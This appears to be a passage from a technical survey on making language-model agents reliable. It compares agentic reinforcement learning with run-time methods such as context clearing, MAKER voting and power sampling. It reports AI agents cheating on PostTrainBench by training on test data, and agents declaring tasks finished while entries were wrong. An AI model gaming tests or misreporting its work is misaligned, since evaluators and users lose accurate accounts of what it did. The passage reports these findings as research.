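They also tested the models on command-line work. The trained models stayed ahead of the starting models even with as many as 128 attempts per task. This result agrees with that of Zhai and colleagues and covers a wider range of tasks.

To compare single actions, Zhu and colleagues collected situations from the middle of runs, half from each model, and had both models generate 16 next actions in each. They scored FrozenLake moves by their exact value, which they could calculate, and DeepCoder-MT actions by the share of tests that the next program passed. The trained 4-billion-weight model did better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones. During training on the programming tasks, success over whole runs rose while the quality of single steps slowly fell.

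The result was different just after a mistake. The trained model then chose the better action in 67.3% of cases on DeepCoder-MT and 65.7% on FrozenLake. When both models continued from the same mistakes to the end of the task, the trained model succeeded more often:

| Success after a mistake | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 22.9% | 38.5% |

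These mistakes were artificial. On FrozenLake, the software made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model rewrote the program so that it passed fewer tests. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to recover from, because whatever misled it is still in the context. But Zhu and colleagues collected 191 failed tool calls from real BFCL runs, about half from each model. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the starting model, so its advantage also appears on real mistakes.

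Better recovery can help an agent finish many more tasks, even if it makes just as many mistakes. In the earlier 50-step example, an agent that went wrong on 5% of its steps finished about 8% of the time. If it immediately corrects 27.2% of its mistakes, it finishes about 16% of the time, and if it corrects 41.4%, about 23%. This is only a rough illustration, because some real mistakes do more harm than others.

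### The effect of turn limits

Recovery takes extra turns, and the trained models lost their advantage when few turns were available. The table shows Pass@8, in per cent, for the 4-billion-parameter model. The models could see how many turns they had left.

| Task and full turn limit | Quarter of the turns: starting model | Trained | All the turns: starting model | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
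| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks become impossible with so few turns. That can't explain the result on the other two, where a model could in principle submit a correct program or query on its first turn. A more likely explanation is that training with plenty of turns puts little pressure on the model to succeed on the first try, because a run that fails three times and then succeeds earns the same reward as one that succeeds immediately.

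Zhu and colleagues tested a simple remedy called BudgetMix, which varies the turn limit between groups of training runs, from a tenth of the full limit to all of it. With GRPO and the smaller model, it beat ordinary training on all four tasks, both with a quarter of the turns and with all of them. On DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix scored 38.1%, compared with 29.2% for ordinary training and 34.0% for the starting model. The weakness under tight limits therefore comes from the usual way of training rather than from agentic reinforcement learning itself.

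The gap between a frozen model and a trained one depends on how long the job is and how serious a mistake would be. It may be small for a job that takes two or three calls. It may also be small for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, because being good at recovering from mistakes doesn't help there.

### Likely steps and unlikely runs

To find out how a model can get better at whole runs without getting better at most steps, Zhu and colleagues examined the probabilities that the starting model assigns to the trained model's behaviour.

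The first test measured how unlikely each action was under the starting model, using the negative logarithm of its probability. On command-line tasks, the trained model's actions averaged 12.20 and the starting model's own actions averaged 10.25, with a large overlap. Most of the trained model's actions were ones the starting model could also have produced.

They then compared how probable each whole run was under the two models, adding up the difference over its turns:

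LLR = Σ [log p(response | history; trained model) − log p(response | history; starting model)]

For successful runs by the trained model, this total reached about 228, compared with 26 for those by the starting model. Small differences in probability multiply over a long run. If each of 40 responses is only twice as likely under the trained model, the whole run is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. On this account, the starting model could plausibly produce any one of the responses but would hardly ever produce all of them in order.

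The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The first measure covers only the actions, but the second also includes the reasoning the model writes before each action, so part of the 228 could come from a change in how the trained model phrases its reasoning. The difference remained large between runs of similar length, so length alone does not explain it, but this comparison does not control for phrasing. A low probability for one exact run also does not imply a low probability of success, because many other runs might solve the same task. The repeated attempts are better evidence that the starting model rarely puts the right steps together.

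If the account is right, the frozen model can already produce the actions a task needs, so a scaffold that catches a mistake early, or asks the model for several actions and picks a good one, might recover part of what training would add.

### Better prompts and better starting models

The starting models in both studies were already post-trained. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which Zhu and colleagues call "base" models, are the post-trained releases, and Alibaba publishes the base versions separately. Both studies therefore measure what agent training adds to a model that can already follow instructions and call tools. A user with a resistant base model would also lack the earlier post-training, which made a much larger difference in METR's 2024 experiment.

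For a model that is already post-trained, a better prompt can sometimes provide most of the gain. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the BFCL tasks that take several turns:

| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's standard prompt | 22.7% |
| A few added instructions for longer conversations | 37.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.4% |

The added instructions account for 14.5 of the 16.7 points. Among other scaffold details, sending the history in the model's own chat format instead of pasting it into one long message added about 6 to 8 points. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the context added about 2 to 5 points for the Qwen3 models. A researcher who trained a model and improved its prompt at the same time could easily attribute both gains to training.

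On another set of tool-calling tests, ACEBench, reinforcement learning raised the same model's score from 65.4% to 77.5% with the standard prompt. An earlier version, trained on 2,600 examples instead of 6,000, had reached only 66.0%, so the amount of data may have mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues did not report a better prompt for ACEBench, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain a user could have had without training. By contrast, fine-tuning the model on 700 examples of longer conversations from public datasets lowered its score on the BFCL tasks from 22.7% to 15.9%, probably because errors in the examples built up from turn to turn.

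### What training costs when the weights are open

Agent training can take little compute for small models. The reinforcement learning by Zhai and colleagues took about 55 hours on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the imitation training took 12 minutes.

A user may not need to know how to do this training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave AI agents a base model and ten hours with one H100, a powerful graphics card, to raise the model's score on a test. The agents had to find or write the training data and choose the method themselves. Renting the card for one run cost up to about $30.

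In the best-known result, on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B base model to a score of 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, scored 91% after an agent trained it, compared with 84% for its developer's version.

However, this test covered only simple calls. The model read one request and a function description, then had to write a correct call with the right values. It did not have to read results, recover from errors or work through many steps. The agents also relied mainly on imitation. Only Claude-based agents used reinforcement learning, and that was on subjects such as mathematics and code.

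Much of the gain probably came from learning the format. The four base models averaged 1.5% on this test before training, and putting solved examples in the context raised the average only to 1.7%. Three of the four scored zero with the examples, although the same approach worked fairly well on other subjects. A scaffold that accepted calls in a more familiar format might have done much better, as one did for the base models that Qin and colleagues tested on software tasks.

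The 89% also needs some caution because the agent that achieved it often cheated on this test. A judge, itself an AI agent, found training on the test's data in runs with three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues gave a run the untrained model's score whenever the judge detected cheating, but note that the judge can make mistakes. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on the test across all four base models, so the large gain does not depend on one run.

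General results were much weaker. Over seven tests, including mathematics, science questions and medical advice, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The base models scored 7.5% with no examples and 18.1% with a few examples in context, so most of the average gain was available without training. Tool calling was the exception. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, still well below the developers' versions.

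Agents that train larger models can fail without detecting it. In *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, Ding and Zhan (2026) had four leading models fine-tune open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. In the main hidden failure, the training error fell and every check looked normal, but the finished model was no better than the original. A user who trained resistant weights could have the same problem, and would need to test the finished model on real tasks to find out.

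## Getting reliability at run time instead of from training

An agent that gets each step right with probability p and can't undo mistakes completes an s-step task with probability pˢ. Agentic reinforcement learning helps mainly by making the model better at recovering from mistakes. Someone who can't train the model can instead use more computation on each run, for example by removing old mistakes from the context, sampling each step several times, or generating many answers and choosing among them.

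Small changes in p have large effects on a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define a model's horizon as the number of steps after which its chance of having made no mistake falls to some level q. That gives

H = ln q / ln p

With q at 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of 693. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, neither of which is generally true.

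### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives a number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

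To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes. A plausible reason is that a language model learns to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

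They tried several remedies that leave the weights alone:

- **Shortening the context.** When the scaffold kept only the most recent turns, Gemma3-12B lasted longer, and the shorter the window, the better it did. This suits a running total, because the model needs nothing from the history except the last total.
- **Self-checking.** The prompt told the model to recheck its previous total before each turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
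- **Voting.** Taking the most common of several answers at each turn helped only slightly, and much less than letting the model spend a similar number of tokens on written reasoning.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in their history was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or it may help that their reasoning from earlier turns is removed from their context. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the benefit is already in a frozen reasoning model's weights but not in a base model's.

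The effect probably matters for real agents too. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotated descriptions of failed runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since an agent may repeat a bad action because it can't generate a better one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which falling accuracy on long tasks fits a build-up of small random errors.

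### Mistakes outside the context

Clearing the history works for a running total because the task has no state outside the text. But when an agent has written the wrong value to a database, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't correct the database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in a grid, such as a plan for the week. They stopped each agent just after it entered a wrong value, edited the history, let another model take over, and measured how many of the next few entries ended up correct.

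A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The right value was in the context in both cases, but the rewritten history also made the entry look finished.

A second experiment, on AppWorld, varied both the history and the database. The table shows how often the next model completed the whole task.

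| | History reports that the change succeeded | History reports that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |

Agents did better in both rows when the history matched the database. The two messages also differed in wording, and only the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, so the history's accuracy may not explain the whole gap. False records also arise without editing. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their grid examples, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of them an entry was wrong even though the agent's own record confirmed it. A scaffold should therefore check the actual state of the files or database before it shortens the history.

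A scaffold can also change where a wrong claim appears to come from. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely reject a wrong claim explicitly when it appears in their own reasoning, but often do when the same words appear to come from a user, a tool or a memory store. Changing the apparent source therefore makes errors easier for a person or a monitoring program to see. It does not make the final answers more accurate, because even when the claim appears in their own reasoning, the models often work out the right answer without mentioning the error.

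Agents also correct many mistakes on their own, so pˢ underestimates their chance of success on work they can undo. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 (52%), often within a few steps. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake on the next step and later reopened the airline's site. Agents recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, although different models did the two kinds of work. All of these models were post-trained, and the base models described earlier were much worse at revising code after a failed test.

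### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) introduced MAKER, a scaffold designed for tasks in which a single mistake means failure. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks.

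MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. The scaffold starts a fresh call to the model. The context contains the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model writes one move and the position that results from it.
3. The scaffold discards the response if it has the wrong format or is longer than 750 tokens.
4. The scaffold repeats these steps until one answer has k more votes than any other.
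5. It records the winning move and passes the new position to the next call.

No call sees the earlier reasoning or the rejected answers, so there is little for the model to self-condition on.

The formula for MAKER's success rate comes from a classic problem about gamblers. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with one another. The right answer's lead then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p. It reaches +k before −k with probability

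1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The puzzle requires this at every one of s steps, so

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999 and s = 1,048,575, the results are:

| Lead required | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|
| k = 1 (no voting) | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| k = 2 | about 35% |
| k = 3 | about 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes an error at any given step about a thousand times less likely, so the lead needed, k, grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Even a model that is wrong one time in ten would have a 98% chance of finishing the puzzle with k = 8, using about ten votes per move.

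Asking for only one move per call matters because votes on long sequences rarely agree. By the same theory, if p is 0.999 and each call produces 10,000 moves, the expected cost is more than 10,000 times as high as with one move per call.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small post-trained model that does not reason at length before answering, and set k to 3. The frozen model solved the puzzle without error in at least three million calls. Most moves needed only the minimum three votes, but one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines solves the same puzzle instantly, so the result is about reliability and has no practical use in itself.

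### When voting fails

Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model is right 45% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers accuracy to 35%, and a larger lead lowers it further.

Errors must also be largely independent, so that a model that gets a step wrong once will probably get it right next time. This mostly held for the Towers of Hanoi. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 positions, it never got the same position wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding malformed and overlong responses made this less common. The model made a mistake in roughly one in a thousand short responses, but in about one in ten responses longer than 700 tokens.

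Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, studied errors that are not independent. They used Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces on a single row must swap places by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 255 for n = 15, and the prompt again gave the strategy. Most moves were easy, but each model got a few positions wrong more than half the time. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with one move per call.

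| Model | n | Voting, as in MAKER | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle at n = 14, never at n = 15 and nearly always at n = 16. An average error rate could not predict this, because a single position where the model keeps making the same mistake makes every attempt fail. Pushkin and Abbé did not include MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious responses. That rule might have helped a little, but a model can also make systematic mistakes in short, well-formed answers, which the rule would not discard.

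Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context when it seems unsure. The scaffold prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, it prompts for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then uses these longer answers to vote on the disputed move. Looking ahead lets the model detect that a move leads to trouble. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if all the first answers agree on it. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models have trouble with different positions, so combining votes from two models might avoid some of these failures.

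### Which agent tasks qualify

Somebody also has to supply the strategy and divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues did both for the Towers of Hanoi, so the model only had to follow instructions. Some office work could be set up the same way, such as applying a written policy to thousands of claims or copying details from letters into a form. A programmer could write the procedure in advance, and each step would need only a little reading. If the steps didn't require understanding language, an ordinary program would do the job better.

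Many of the tasks people want agents for are different. In program repair, for example, nobody can list the steps beforehand, because the agent's next step depends on the last test result. The agent's errors are also unlikely to be independent. The best base models in the experiments described earlier failed many repair tasks in all eight attempts, which suggests that their mistakes were systematic. Votes are also hard to count, because two correct edits seldom match word for word. A model could judge whether two edits are equivalent, but it would sometimes be wrong.

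A scaffold could still use voting to choose individual actions within a longer run, since it can collect several proposals before carrying one out. This would be most useful before an action that the agent can't undo.

Meyerson and colleagues report only one test beyond the puzzle, a preliminary one on multiplying large numbers, in which the model also had to divide up the work. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces. The researchers describe the results as promising, but multiplication has exact answers and a known method, so the results are weak evidence that a model could divide up a software project in the same way.

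### Sampling in place of reinforcement learning

MAKER makes each step more reliable. Another approach is to generate a whole answer many times and favor the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. If reinforcement learning mostly raises the frequency of good answers that a model can already produce, this kind of sampling might do the same without changing any weights.

Karan and Du (2025) proposed one such method, power sampling, in *Reasoning with Sampling*. It is meant to produce a text x with probability proportional to p(x)ᵅ, where p(x) is the probability that the model would normally produce x. They set α to 4, which strongly favours likely texts.

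Power sampling differs from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model has three possible answers, one beginning with A that has a probability of 40%, and two beginning with B that have 30% each. Lowering the temperature by the equivalent amount favours B as the first token, because B is likelier overall (60% against 40%), so it produces the A answer only about 16% of the time. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, so it produces the A answer 61% of the time.

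Nobody can calculate p(x)ᵅ for every possible text, so the method approximates it:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after that point.
3. The software keeps the new version if it is sufficiently probable compared with the old one, and otherwise usually goes back to the old one.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block.

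Karan and Du compared this with reinforcement learning by GRPO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model.

| | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (short programs) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

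Power sampling came close to the trained model on mathematics and science and beat it on programming. But the trained model's reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems, so the model was at a disadvantage on programming. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, produced most of the improvement.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026) question whether the method works for the reason given. They found that power samplers do not get close to their target distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In practice, the samplers search for likely texts and keep the most likely. A simpler method writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, copies the four most probable and drops the rest. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for a newer power sampler and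 63.1% for low temperature alone.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the target distribution more closely. The base model then collapsed into very short answers, because a short text usually has a higher total probability than a long one. Imperfect samplers avoid this problem because they never fully match the target distribution. Someone with a frozen model can still use the simpler method, but gains on the science questions were small and inconsistent.

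### Decisions the base model would not make

Power sampling failed to replace training on harder mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it in October on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They compared two base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

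| | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

The trained models stayed about 6 to 14 points ahead of power sampling. Even on MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the smaller model's gain from training. It looks worse here than in Karan and Du's experiments partly because the ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature.

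To find out what the training had added, Zhang and colleagues had the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B generate answers together. At each step, they sampled from the base model if both versions ranked the same token first, and otherwise used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training.

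This explains why power sampling fell short. It makes the model's more probable answers more frequent, so it can't help much where the model gives the wrong token the highest probability. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The improvement came from the trained model's choices, each of which also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

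Only some of the gain is easy to copy. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered about a third of the gain. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. About three-quarters of the borrowed changes that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary rewordings, which no simple rule could have predicted.

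Someone whose model weights resist training could not use the combined method directly, because it requires a trained version of the same model. Proxy-tuning, described earlier, gets its corrections from a smaller trained model instead, but it is an open question whether a small model would make the right corrections on problems this hard.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base version of Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of these problems at least once, and the trained version solved 61.4%. A user who can recognise a correct answer could therefore do as well with the frozen base model by making enough attempts. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000.

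In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes a way to predict when repeated sampling will be enough, based on two properties of a base model: how often it produces a complete correct solution, and how reliably it can carry out the individual steps. Sampling can replace training if complete solutions turn up reasonably often. If the model can do every step but almost never combines them, sampling whole answers will rarely work, and reinforcement learning can fail too because it has no successes to reward. Qu found this in experiments with small models on artificial tasks. In such cases, a scaffold that divides up the work, as MAKER does, may be the better choice. If the model can't do the steps at all, neither approach will help.

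The tests of power sampling all used single written answers. An agent's run also contains results from tools, and rewriting an earlier step means undoing whatever the agent did afterwards. That is possible for code in a test environment that the software can reset, but not for an email someone has already read.

### Paying on every run or once

The developer pays for training once, but a user pays for voting and repeated sampling on every run. MAKER needs about k/(2p − 1) calls per step, or just over three when p is 0.999 and k is 3, and every call rereads the strategy. The calls can run in parallel, so the job need not take three times as long. For answers of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500, power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that answering a set of questions this way takes about as much computation as one pass of reinforcement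 learning over the same number of questions, with eight attempts at each.

If training takes F units of compute, an ordinary run takes c, and the run-time method multiplies c by r, training uses less compute overall after F / ((r − 1)c) runs. The reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model described earlier took 55 hours on one graphics card. If an ordinary run took a minute on the same card and power sampling took 8.84 minutes, training would use less compute overall after about 420 runs. This assumes that the two methods give equally good results and that training doesn't make the model's runs longer. In practice it may, since the trained Qwen3-4B wrote answers twice as long as the base model's.

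A business that handles thousands of requests a day would therefore usually prefer a model it can train, but the extra cost per run may hardly matter to someone with a few valuable tasks.
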